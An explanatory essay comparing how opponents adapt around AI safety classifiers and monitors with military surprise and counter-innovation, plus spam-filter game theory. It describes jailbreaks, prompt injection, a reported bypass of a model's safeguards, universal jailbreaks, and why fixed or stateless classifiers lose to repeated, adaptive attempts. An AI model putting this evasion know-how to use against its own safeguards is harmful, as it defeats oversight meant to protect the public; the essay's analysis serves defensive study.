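# How adversaries adapt around AI safety measures in contested settings

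## What is a safety measure in a contested setting?

In AI safety, a safeguard is any technical or procedural measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else do so. Companies that sell access to AI models use safeguards to withhold help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Armed forces use them to keep weapons from firing on civilians or on their own side. A setting is contested when someone wants the outcome a safeguard is meant to prevent and can change their behaviour to get it. Adaptation means that this opponent finds another way to reach the same aim.

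In an invented example, a camera at a border post photographs each lorry, a program scores how likely the lorry is to carry contraband, and guards search every lorry above a set score. In trials on a year of old photographs, the program flags 90% of lorries carrying contraband and 2% of lorries without it. The post starts using the program in January. By March the smugglers have lost enough cargo to work out which sorts of lorry the guards stop, and they begin to use another sort. By June the program flags only 40% of lorries carrying contraband. The software hasn't changed, and guards still search lorries without contraband at the old rate. The guards notice only that seizures have fallen, which would also happen if smuggling had declined.

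### Classifiers and their two errors

The program at the border post is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs, outputs or objects into classes such as "search" and "wave through". Its threshold is the score at which the guards act. A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier blocks, here an honest driver's lorry. A false negative is a harmful case that it lets through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

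AI services run classifiers on conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. These smaller AI systems check requests and answers during the conversation. When one detects potentially dangerous hacking work, it stops Fable 5 from responding, and the request goes to a less capable model. The classifiers also block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary of what they block still reaches nothing dangerous.

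The margin produces false positives by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so people who wanted help with a lab result or a symptom got the weaker model. False negatives also occur. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government testing, notes that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, without the user needing a trick.

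Military classifiers are older than today's AI and make the same two kinds of error: they miss threats and flag harmless objects. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew, after mistaking it for a missile that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed and that the Patriot's programmed criteria for recognising such missiles were wide. Wide criteria work roughly like a safety margin in an AI service, in that they let fewer missiles through but misclassify more harmless objects as missiles. Such a misclassification can do much more harm than a chatbot wrongly blocking a user, who loses some time.

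Such errors have not stopped. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea and hit one. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15E fighters, and on 4 December 2026 an American aircraft downed an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

### Monitors and rules of engagement

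A classifier judges one case at a time, whereas a monitor is a person or system that watches use over a longer period and can raise an alarm or cut off access. At an AI service, the monitor may be a team that searches past conversations for patterns of misuse and bans the accounts behind them. Two hundred questions about a company's network from one account in a night may indicate misuse, even if any one of them alone would not.

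The military counterpart is the watch. At Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, a night crew monitored intelligence reports and radar screens. In the early hours of 28 January 2024, they received a warning that local militias had discussed an attack. About ninety minutes later, an unknown object appeared on the radar, but the crew were watching a friendly drone come in to land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat, which was a false negative by a human monitor. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation, reports that the object, a drone, struck four minutes after it appeared, killing three soldiers and wounding more than seventy people.

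Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, against whom and with what force a military unit or system may act. They are military directives and not part of the law of war. A textbook chapter titled *Rules of Engagement* illustrates this with a famous early example, the order at Bunker Hill in 1775 to hold fire until the whites of the enemy's eyes were visible. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, explains that the American standing rules let a unit defend itself against a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force, or against hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. Once the proper authority has declared a group hostile, troops may engage people because they belong to it, without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent.

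AI services have written rules that serve a similar purpose. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. A difficult group in between includes penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a client's system with permission. The same request can support a crime or legitimate work, depending on who makes it and under what authority. Anthropic blocks these requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

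The rules and the classifier depend on each other. The Patriot crew followed their self-defence rules in 2003, but the inquiry found that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment was not working.

### Accident and opposition

Equipment fails and crews get tired even when no one is trying to harm them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from within the US Defense Department, lists drift among the problems of military AI. Drift occurs when sensors degrade or incoming data slowly stop resembling the model's training data. Such unfamiliar inputs are called out of distribution, and a model's outputs on them become unreliable. Drift can be severe, but it is not a response to the system's weaknesses, just as fog does not thicken because a camera copes badly with it. An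 engineer can therefore count the foggy days, measure the errors on them, and estimate an error rate that will roughly hold next winter.

Opponents make this calculation unreliable, because a trial error rate is an average over the cases in the trial. Suppose that of every 100 smuggling lorries in the border post's old photographs, 90 were of sorts that the program always recognises and 10 were of a sort that it never does. Its score of 90 in 100 was accurate for that mixture, but the smugglers choose the mixture. If 60 in 100 of them drive the unrecognised sort, the score falls to 40, and if all of them do, it falls to zero.

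Laboratory evidence on AI safeguards supports this. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, generally against fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The team used ample computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so the results discredit the original tests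 but do not show that an ordinary user could break the defences.

A later comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap. It took the most successful attack on each of several defences and averaged the success rates. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks, in which attackers could revise their attempts. On a second model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, drawn from those already found vulnerable, so some of the gap may come from that selection. The direction agrees with the earlier work, though the size of the gap clearly depends on the defence, the model and the attacker.

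Organisations often assign the two problems to different offices. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable and a security team might look for familiar software flaws, without either checking whether a doctored sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously. The robot would pass both reviews even if it had this weakness.

After a real failure, it can be hard to tell which problem caused it. Investigators of the Tower 22 attack found an exhausted crew, poor training and radars that could not tell whether an approaching object was a drone. The militants may also have expected the friendly drone's landing to limit the base's view, and timed their own drone to match. The Army cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and added training. Those changes make sense if the failure was an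 accident. But if the attackers did time their drone to the landing, a rested crew will still have to watch predictable landings, and the enemy will know when they happen.

Adversaries can also cause false positives without intending to. The Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets three days after entering the Red Sea, where Houthi forces had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times in little over a year. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, blames rushed training and failing identification and data-link systems. It also reports that the Houthis responded faster than expected that night, so commanders sent returning strike aircraft against incoming drones and missiles. The ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

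### Kinds of opponent

"The adversary" covers anyone from a bored teenager to an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a five-step scale of attackers with rough upper limits for staff, time and money. RAND built the scale for the theft of AI companies' secrets. It also applies fairly well to people who want to get around a safeguard, but it does not cover armies in the field. The table applies the scale's figures to four types of opponent. The last column and the row on armies are based on general reasoning, not on RAND's study.

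| Opponent | People and skill | Money and patience | What they can usually observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | One person with limited expertise | Up to $1,000; days | Refusals, and whatever others have published |
| Criminal group | About ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million; months | Responses across many accounts; sometimes an insider's knowledge |
| State service | 100 specialists, or 1,000 for a top priority | $10 million and a year, up to $1 billion and several years | All of this, plus intercepted communications and recruited staff |
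| Army in the field | Trained units with their own intelligence staff | A war budget; the length of the campaign | What draws fire and what does not; captured equipment |

A skilled professional working alone, with several weeks and up to $10,000, falls between the first two rows. RAND puts insiders at the same level as criminal syndicates. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money than a syndicate but already has access that the syndicate would have to break in to get.

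The owner's choices affect what an opponent can observe as much as the opponent's budget does. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: the attacker sees only the final output, the output and the numerical scores behind it, or everything inside the model. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, gives even a casual misuser the highest level of access. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it or fix the copies they have downloaded.

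Owners sometimes try to hide a safeguard. When Fable 5 came out, one of its safeguards, on requests about developing frontier language models, worked without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. Armies make a similar choice. The United States publishes the general principles of self-defence in its standing rules of engagement but keeps the annexes on particular kinds of operation secret. Secrecy delays an opponent's adaptation, and the length of the delay depends on how often the opponent can watch the measure at work.

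### Four meanings of "eroded"

People say that a safeguard has eroded, or that someone has "broken" it, about four quite different situations.

The mildest kind of failure is that somebody has bypassed the measure once. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks because it couldn't check its users' nationality. Anthropic's own tests then showed that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It classed the bypass as a minor intrusion into the safety margin and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also produces more false positives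 in routine coding. Anthropic had the most to lose from a harsher verdict, but government testers also judged both the old and new safeguards to be extremely strong.

A reliable bypass is more serious, especially if it is universal, meaning it works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The forbidden answers it extracted with them were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But its testers are experts, and it expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like their most difficult ones.

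The third meaning is that many people can get past the measure. They need no skill themselves if somebody with skill has published a method. Anthropic separates these questions in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. The scale scores how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can obtain it. The first score can fall even if the technique doesn't change. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to a famous software flaw would have been severe in 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score nothing today, because every scanner detects it.

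Finally, the owner may drop or shrink a measure because it causes too many problems. Anthropic stopped hiding its language-model safeguard within days, after what Fortune (2026) describes as sharp criticism from across the AI community, including safety experts who usually side with the company. In August 2026 it narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous and ambiguous requests. If so, the change made the classifier more accurate and removed little protection. At the border post, a queue of angry honest drivers might persuade the guards to raise the threshold without making the checks more accurate, and more contraband would then get through even if the smugglers had learned nothing.

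## What does military scholarship say about surprise and counter-innovation?

Historians and political scientists have long studied how armies respond when an enemy gains an advantage. Most accept that a new weapon or method loses some of its value once the enemy has faced it. They disagree about how much that loss ultimately matters and whether either side can stay ahead for long.

### Innovation and adaptation

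Murray, in *Military Adaptation in War* (2011), a history of armed forces that had to change while fighting, uses "innovation" for change in peacetime and "adaptation" for change in war. Peacetime planners have time to think a problem through, but they can't be sure a new method works because they can't test it in combat. Commanders at war have little time, but they can learn from the results of each battle. The enemy is learning too, so the problem changes while they work on it. In this sense, the smugglers at the border post adapt when they switch lorries, and the guards adapt if they then retrain their program. A counter-innovation is a new tool or method that one side develops to cancel the advantage of the other side's innovation.

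Other scholars define innovation differently, and the field has no agreed definition. One writer may count a change as an innovation while another sees only a new use of an old tactic. The definition affects the findings, because someone who counts only large, deliberate reforms will mostly find changes that senior leaders started.

*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) starts from an influential 2006 survey by Adam Grissom, which sorted explanations of innovation from the field's early decades into four schools. They attributed innovation to relations between civilian leaders and military mavericks, rivalry between services, rivalry between branches of one service, or culture. All four mostly described change from above. Grissom asked for more research on change from below, and researchers soon found plenty of material in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

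Some newer research casts doubt on how far such change spreads. Griffin describes work by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggests that units can adapt so well locally that the army as a whole feels less need to learn. Nina Kollars studied soldiers who built their own gun trucks, ordinary lorries with added armour and weapons. The soldiers solved the immediate problem through informal networks, without necessarily changing the institution. A report that an army adapted may therefore mean only that some of its units did.

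### How long an advantage lasts

*Innovation and Adaptation in War* (2025), by Tattar, who teaches at the US Naval War College, disputes the common view that armed forces win by innovating early and often. Rivals soon copy a successful way of fighting or find a counter to it, and the first user's advantage disappears. A large innovation can also reduce a force's readiness and its ability to change again. A force that has reorganised around one idea may therefore lose its advantage and be poorly prepared for the enemy's next move. Tattar argues that successful adaptation depends more often than not on a flexible and well-positioned organisation.

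Tattar examines five campaigns: the Royal Navy against German submarines in the First World War, the US Navy against Japanese naval aircraft in the Second, the US Air Force against North Vietnamese air defences, the Royal Navy in the Falklands War, and the Japanese navy against American submarines from 1941 to 1945. All five took place at sea or in the air, where fighting depends heavily on complex equipment, so they are a weaker guide to wars against guerrillas. The Japanese case shows that an advantage does not fade by itself. American submarines were still sinking Japanese merchant ships in the last months of the war because Japan never found an adequate way to counter them.

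Tattar argues that an innovation's early advantages disappear too quickly in wartime for a force to rely on them to win. That standard does not translate into a number of months. An innovation could fail it and still work for two years, which would be a very long time for a chatbot filter to last. The Signal (2025), a magazine that applied the argument to Ukraine, points out that both armies there now have drones and know how to counter them.

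A short-lived advantage can still do enormous damage. Wirtz (2023), in *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation*, agrees that opponents usually counter tactical novelties quickly, but one example he gives is the wooden fins that let Japanese torpedoes run in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor. Japan needed the fins to work for only one morning, and the US Navy had not anticipated them.

Wirtz also describes lasting changes. After the Battle of Midway in 1942, the US Navy cancelled its planned Montana-class battleships, and the aircraft carrier took over as the main warship. That changed naval warfare permanently, but it did not give one navy a permanent lead, since Japan had carriers too. Andrew Krepinevich claims in the subtitle of a book, which Overy (2024) reviews in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, that disruptive innovation "determines the fates of great powers". The distinction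 between a lasting change and a lasting lead helps show that Krepinevich and Tattar disagree less than it seems. Both could be right about a war like Germany's attack on France in 1940, which was over in six weeks. The French needed to recover within that time, so it would not have helped them if the German method had stopped working a year later.

### Recovery from surprise: the missiles of 1973

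In *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011), then an Israeli colonel, argues that armies rely too much on intelligence and on efforts to predict the next battlefield, which generally fail. He thinks they should prepare to recover from surprise.

Marcus (2014), in a review also titled *On Flexibility*, sets out Finkel's scale of recovery. At the top of the scale is a force that recovers completely and then presents the enemy with a new problem. Next is a force that neutralises the damage but poses no new problem, followed by one that only reduces the damage. A force that can't do even that has failed. Finkel applies the scale to seven cases, four successes and three failures, and attributes the difference to several kinds of flexibility. Doctrine should allow more than one way of fighting, units should have a variety of weapons, commanders should be able to change their minds, and the force needs a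 way to spread lessons.

One of the successes is Germany's answer to chaff, the metal strips that British bombers dropped to confuse German radar. *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel* (Asher, 2015) describes how the Germans first fitted fighters with guns that fired upwards into the bombers' undersides. They then built a receiver that chaff did not affect, and used it to track the whole stream of bombers by following transmissions from equipment on the British lead aircraft.

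The 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours is a harder test. On 6 October, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Saggers, Soviet guided missiles that infantry could carry and fire at tanks from long range. A dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles stood behind them. Israel had won the 1967 war with tanks and aircraft, and its commanders expected to win the same way again. Many of their tanks advanced without infantry or much artillery, and instead of other tanks they met dug-in soldiers with missiles.

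Murray's 2009 paper for the Pentagon, an earlier version of the book, gives the losses day by day. In one early attack, the Israelis lost 17 of 21 tanks. By the morning of 7 October, the armoured division already in the Sinai had 110 of its 290 tanks left. On 8 October a reserve division under Avraham Adan attacked and lost nearly 70 of its 170 tanks. Ariel Sharon's division attacked on the 9th, against orders, and lost more than 50. Each reserve division attacked without knowing what had caused the earlier heavy losses.

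The regional headquarters could have passed that information on, but it was issuing orders that had little to do with events at the front. This mattered because most of the army was still on its way, and those soldiers most needed the lesson but had not been there when their colleagues learned it. Israel had an active force of 75,000 and reserves of 350,000, according to another account of the war, from West Point's Modern War Institute.

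The divisions recovered once they stopped attacking. Adan met his brigade and battalion commanders every evening to go over what each had learned and what to change the next day. Their basic solution was to use infantry, artillery and tanks together. A Sagger operator had to steer the missile by hand until it hit, so firing at the operator could make it miss. One Israeli officer told Murray that working out these tactics took nearly five days. By 17 October, Israeli forces could destroy 50 to 60 Egyptian tanks in an ambush and lose only one of their own to a Sagger.

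Finkel counts this as a success for an army with an informal, improvising culture, and the speed of adaptation at the front supports that. Murray is much harsher, arguing that the soldiers and junior officers adapted with heavy loss of life while their generals quarrelled and the army as an organisation gave them too little help. They disagree partly because Finkel is judging a division's tactics, while Murray is judging how well the whole army learned.

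Sources also conflict on whether the Israelis shared lessons between units. A Modern War Institute article on training for surprise praises them for telling other units what worked, but Murray found no channel for this, even an informal one, in the first days on the Suez front. Murray relies heavily on interviews and memoirs by commanders, some of whom remained bitter enemies, so individual accusations need caution. But if lessons were reaching other units, it is hard to explain why three divisions in turn made much the same mistake.

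Egypt's decisions also contributed to the recovery. A lull after the first four days gave the Israelis time to regroup. On 14 October, under pressure from Syria, Egypt sent its tanks beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles and lost more than 250. Murray thinks this attack saved Israel from a possible serious defeat. The case therefore supports the value of flexibility but can't show that flexibility alone would have been enough.

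Prediction may have been more useful than Finkel thinks. Israel knew before the war that Egypt had both kinds of missile, but according to the Modern War Institute article, Israeli analysts missed how the Egyptians would combine them, and why. The article describes the surprise as a result of co-evolution, in which each side develops in response to the other. Israeli aircraft had dominated the 1967 war, so Egypt built a defence against aircraft. Israel could have looked at its own greatest success to see where Egypt was likely to adapt.

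Asher, a retired intelligence officer, makes the related objection that knowing an enemy's capabilities and plans still prevents more surprises than it causes. Murray's history also suggests that preparation helps forces adapt, because those that test their ideas honestly in peacetime recognise sooner that a war is not going as they expected. An army with only vague expectations would have trouble noticing that they were wrong.

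### When an innovation weakens its owner

Tattar's warning applies even to innovations that work, while the political scientist Kendrick Kuo asks when an innovation makes a force worse at fighting. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, describes innovation as a balance between creating new ways of fighting and destroying old ones, in which the destruction can outweigh the gain. Kuo argues this happens when a state takes on more security commitments while its military resources shrink. Officers who can't sustain both the old and the new then put their hopes in a specialised new method and cut the capabilities it is supposed to replace, so the force can't fall back on them if the new method disappoints. George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement* (2025) reports that Kuo is completing a book on the subject.

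The Israeli army of 1973 fits part of this description. It had relied on aircraft for much of the work of artillery and had neglected training tanks, infantry and guns to fight together. When the Saggers appeared, its units called urgently for infantry. They recovered sooner because many of their veterans had trained and fought in the older, combined way, an apparently outdated skill that provided most of the solution.

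Kuo's proposed cause, overstretched resources, fits Israel less well. Israel seems to have specialised in tanks and aircraft because it had just won a war with them, and overconfidence explains that at least as well as a shortage of money. Success and scarcity may lead organisations to discard the same things. For anyone deciding which old measure to drop, the effect matters more than the motive, but a rich and successful force would not recognise its own risk in a theory about overstretched ones.

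### Can one side keep learning faster?

If every advantage fades, the ability to produce the next one might be the advantage that lasts. Clark, Crone and Patt call this ability "Adaptation in Contact" in *The Quick and the Dead* (2026), a report from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Engineers use data from contact with the enemy to change software, tactics or equipment, and the force receives the tested change before the enemy can react. The cycle then repeats. Its speed matters more between battles than during them, because a clever decision in one fight helps only the unit that made it.

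Clark and colleagues support the claim with an analytical model and the example of Ukraine's naval drones. After each attack, small teams used the data sent back to alter the drones' hulls, payloads and control systems. A small force used these drones to keep Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroy ships inside defended ports. Ukraine also used missiles against the fleet, so the drones and their designers account for only part of this success.

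Clark and colleagues compare such a lead to the one Prussia gained from railways. Every major power in nineteenth-century Europe had railways, but only Prussia built the organisation to move armies by rail quickly, and it won a series of wars. Today's powers all have access to AI, cloud computing and cheap sensors. The first to organise these technologies for rapid learning could gain a lead that their report calls "potentially insurmountable".

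The railway example is also evidence against this conclusion. After 1871 other European powers copied Prussian staff work and planned their own mobilisations by rail, and in 1914 Germany's head start did not bring the quick victory its generals had planned. A system for learning is itself an innovation, so Tattar's argument should apply to it. Such a system is probably harder to copy than a drone, because a rival must change how its engineers, commanders and budget officials work together. The lead could therefore last longer, but it would still be temporary.

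Clark and colleagues want a force to learn faster, and Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, would also slow the enemy's learning. In *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, a speech on military learning, Ryan breaks adaptation into five tasks: a force must understand its surroundings, form a view of what will succeed, change accordingly, keep and share what it learns, and measure the results. Counter-adaptation means attacking the enemy's ability to do all five. A force can deceive the enemy about the situation and about what works, encourage the enemy's bad habits, disrupt the spread of lessons, and distort the feedback.

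Ryan points out that the Russian army tends to replace or punish commanders who seem to have failed, so honest reports of failure have trouble reaching the top. Russia created this problem itself. Similarly, although Egypt seems to have jammed much of the Israeli radio network in 1973, most of the confusion came from Israel's own headquarters. These cases show how much damage poor learning does, but they are weaker evidence that an enemy can cause it on purpose.

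The side that learns fastest also faces a risk. Ryan wants armies to use AI to collect and analyse lessons, but warns that an enemy could corrupt the data or the system without anyone noticing. The army would then keep making the wrong changes quickly and confidently.

### How far the comparison with AI safeguards holds

These scholars wrote about armed forces, so applying their ideas to an AI service is an extrapolation. The roles are easy enough to match. A company innovates when it releases a new classifier, a person who finds a jailbreak produces a counter-innovation, and the company adapts when it retrains the classifier. But the circumstances differ in ways that both help and hurt the company.

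AI companies are helped most by being able to repair safeguards centrally. A company runs its model on computers it owns or rents, so a change to a safeguard can reach every user at once. Anthropic could deploy its new classifier after the bypass of June 2026 without persuading thousands of customers to install anything. It didn't face the problem the Israeli army had when a reserve division drove into the Sinai without hearing what had happened the day before.

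That holds within one company, but separate companies could repeat the experience of the three Israeli divisions, because a bypass that one provider has fixed may still work on another's model. Amazon's researchers reported the June bypass, but competitors don't always have a reason to share such findings, and the first to learn of a weakness may prefer to keep quiet about it.

A provider can also keep and examine far more of its opponents' activity than an army can, because every attempt to misuse the service passes through its systems. However, it may not recognise an attempt when it sees one. Adan could tell from the burning tanks that the attack had failed, whereas a successful jailbreak can look like an ordinary conversation. The attacker knows immediately whether the model answered, but the provider may not learn that it missed the jailbreak until months later, if at all.

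An army usually knows which enemy it is fighting, but an AI provider faces many kinds of opponent at once and can't identify most of them. Ryan's counter-adaptation is harder to use against them because it exploits the habits of a particular organisation. People who swap jailbreaks online, for example, have no commander who punishes them for reporting failure. They boast about their successes, which teaches others what works but can also alert the provider.

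The Israeli answer to the Sagger missile depended on firing at the person steering it, which an AI provider can't do to an attacker. It can close an account, report a crime or go to court, but someone it has banned may return under another name. Attackers can also experiment far more than an army can, because an army that tries the wrong tactic loses people and equipment, while a jailbreaker may lose only ten minutes and an account.

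Deception is also more awkward for a company than for an army, because misleading opponents about its defences can also mislead millions of customers. Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard on Fable 5, for example, withheld feedback from honest users as well as potential opponents. This limits how far a commercial service can follow Ryan's advice, even if the advice is sound.

Some misuse would also do its harm before any repair could help. A quick fix prevents most of the damage from a bypass that lets someone write abusive messages for an afternoon, but it can't take back the missing step in making a weapon once a capable group has it. Such a group needs the bypass to work only once, just as the Japanese planners before Pearl Harbor needed their new torpedoes to work once. Theories that measure success over many engagements tend to underrate this case.

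Most of these differences disappear when the safeguard sits on a weapon, so the military cases apply almost directly. A classifier that separates civilian from military vehicles faces an enemy army, which may capture equipment to study and loses people when its guesses about the classifier are wrong. The owner may have to update thousands of devices over poor connections, and some will go into battle with outdated software.

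For AI services, the theories lead to different expectations. The table states them as predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Source | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tattar | A new safeguard loses much of its value once capable opponents have met it, and providers that can change do better than those with the best safeguard at launch | An unchanged safeguard holds for years against well-funded opponents |
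| Finkel | Providers differ most in how they recover from bypasses they did not foresee | Providers that predict bypasses well suffer little harm, even if they recover slowly |
| Murray | Honest testing before release leads to faster repair, and bypasses recur where nobody passes on the lesson | Providers with poor tests repair just as fast, and isolated companies avoid one another's mistakes |
| Kuo, in *Military Magic* | A stretched provider that cuts older controls to pay for a new one ends up with weaker protection | Providers that have dropped their older controls do no worse when the new one fails |
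| Clark and colleagues | A provider that repairs faster than opponents find bypasses pulls further ahead | Each repair only restores the previous balance |
| Ryan | Opponents with poor feedback adapt more slowly | Opponents get past hidden safeguards as quickly as visible ones |

Several of these views could be true together. For example, a provider might recover quickly, as Finkel recommends, and still suffer from having dropped its human reviewers. The sharpest disagreement is about what happens after many rounds. If Clark and colleagues are right, each new bypass of a well-run service should tend to take more effort than the last. If a learning system instead loses its edge, as Tattar expects other innovations to, opponents will improve their methods and the effort will stop rising.

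The more hopeful view is more likely to hold for a hosted service than in most wars, because the developer can repair the service centrally. Developers can't repair open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so opponents can keep learning from a safeguard that never changes.

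## Why does a fixed safeguard lose ground to an opponent who learns?

A safeguard that never changes gives its opponents a fixed problem to solve. Computer scientists have studied this situation for more than twenty years, mostly in junk email, where both sides adapt quickly and examples are plentiful. Their models help explain how much an opponent gains by learning and who bears the burden when the defender responds.

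### Adversarial classification

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The defender first trains a filter on existing mail, as if nobody would react to it. A message altered too much no longer sells the product, so the spammer looks for the least damaging changes that would get each blocked message through. If even those changes would lose more than they gained, the spammer leaves the message alone. The defender then builds a new filter that accounts for the spammer's response.

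The original spam filter gave each word a score based on how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail. It added up the scores and blocked messages with a high total, so a spammer could lower the total by adding words more common in legitimate mail. The test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer reacted, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message.

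A filter designed to account for the added words missed only 93 messages. For each message that looked innocent, it estimated how likely a spammer was to have produced that exact text by disguising a different message. This approach helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The original filter then missed 408 messages, and the new one missed 164.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the original filter's scores but didn't expect the defender to anticipate the disguise. A real defender would have to guess the spammer's costs, and spammers would eventually notice the new filter and respond.

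### Who moves first

Game theorists call this kind of contest a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it and chooses their best reply. The leader should therefore judge each option by how well it works after that reply. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer model spam filtering this way, with the filter's owner as leader. A company that releases a classifier for an AI service is in a similar position, because opponents can probe the classifier before deciding what to do.

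The owner doesn't always have to lead. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how quickly each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can write emails to get past it. If the owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers become the leaders, because they have to write messages that will still work after the filter adapts.

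In practice, a safeguard is fixed if its opponents can change faster than its owner can. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the difference in speed is large and that the owner can see what its opponents are doing. The second condition is hard to meet for an AI company that misses successful jailbreaks.

### Who pays when the threshold moves

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. At launch, it catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones. Opponents then learn to word their requests so that they score lower, and the catch rate falls to 60%. The owner can restore it to 95% by lowering the threshold, but the classifier will then wrongly block 4% of honest requests.

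| Stage | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests let through | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 |
| After opponents adapt | 60 | 40 | about 10,000 |
| After the owner lowers the threshold | 95 | 5 | about 40,000 |

Lowering the threshold restores the protection the service had at launch, but it also blocks about 30,000 more honest requests every day, or roughly 860 for each of the 35 malicious requests it stops. The opponents had to reword their requests, but their adaptation burdens honest users more.

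A rise to 4% is also fairly mild. If the scores of honest and malicious requests followed bell curves of equal width, the owner could reverse the same drop from 95% to 60% only by accepting a false positive rate of about 17.5%, or 175,000 honest requests a day.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove a related result for decisions such as lending, where honest people also adapt. Creditworthy borrowers sometimes open credit lines just to improve their scores. Milli and colleagues define "social burden" as the average cost a deserving person must bear to be accepted. Under their assumptions, an institution that improves its accuracy by guarding against gaming always increases this burden. The threshold that is most accurate after everyone has adapted is also the most burdensome one worth considering, so they recommend weighing accuracy against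 burden and often choosing a lower threshold.

The spam experiment is a counterexample. When Dalvi and colleagues' filter anticipated the added words, its false positives fell from two to none. A spammer who disguises messages rarely sends an undisguised one, so an email that openly looks like spam is more likely to be legitimate. The defender could use this new knowledge of the opponent to better separate spam from legitimate mail, which owners who can only move a threshold cannot do.

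### Repeated attempts

A 95% catch rate gives much less protection when the opponent can keep trying. If the classifier has an independent 95% chance of blocking each attempt, its chance of blocking fifty in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The opponent therefore has about a 92% chance of getting at least one attempt through. That chance passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. To keep it below 5% over fifty attempts, the classifier would need about a 99.9% chance of blocking each one.

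Attempts often aren't independent, meaning that the result of one can affect the odds of the next. If a classifier always returns the same result for the same text, sending a blocked request fifty times is no better than sending it once. Fifty rewordings of one idea help more, but a classifier that detects the idea will tend to block most of them. But an opponent who learns from each refusal may do better than 92%.

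A defender who sees only the current prompt has to judge the thirtieth variation of a request as if it were the first, whereas a monitor with access to the whole history may recognise the pattern and close the account. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which models misuse of a language model over several turns, distinguishes these two kinds of defender and calls the first "stateless".

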